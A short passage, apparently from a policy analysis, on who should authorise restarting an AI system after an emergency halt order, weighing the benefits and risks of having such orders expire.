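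Neither the American bill nor any instrument in the survey specifies who may approve a restart or on what evidence. Anthropic restored its models in stages after the June 2026 withdrawal without any such rule. Perez suggests that emergency orders should state the conditions for restarting and who certifies that they are met, and should expire after a short period unless officials show again that the orders are needed. Expiry would keep a mistaken order from lasting indefinitely, but it would also let a dangerous system restart if investigators needed longer than the law allowed. The length of the period should therefore depend on how long a diagnosis takes and how much harm another failure would do.
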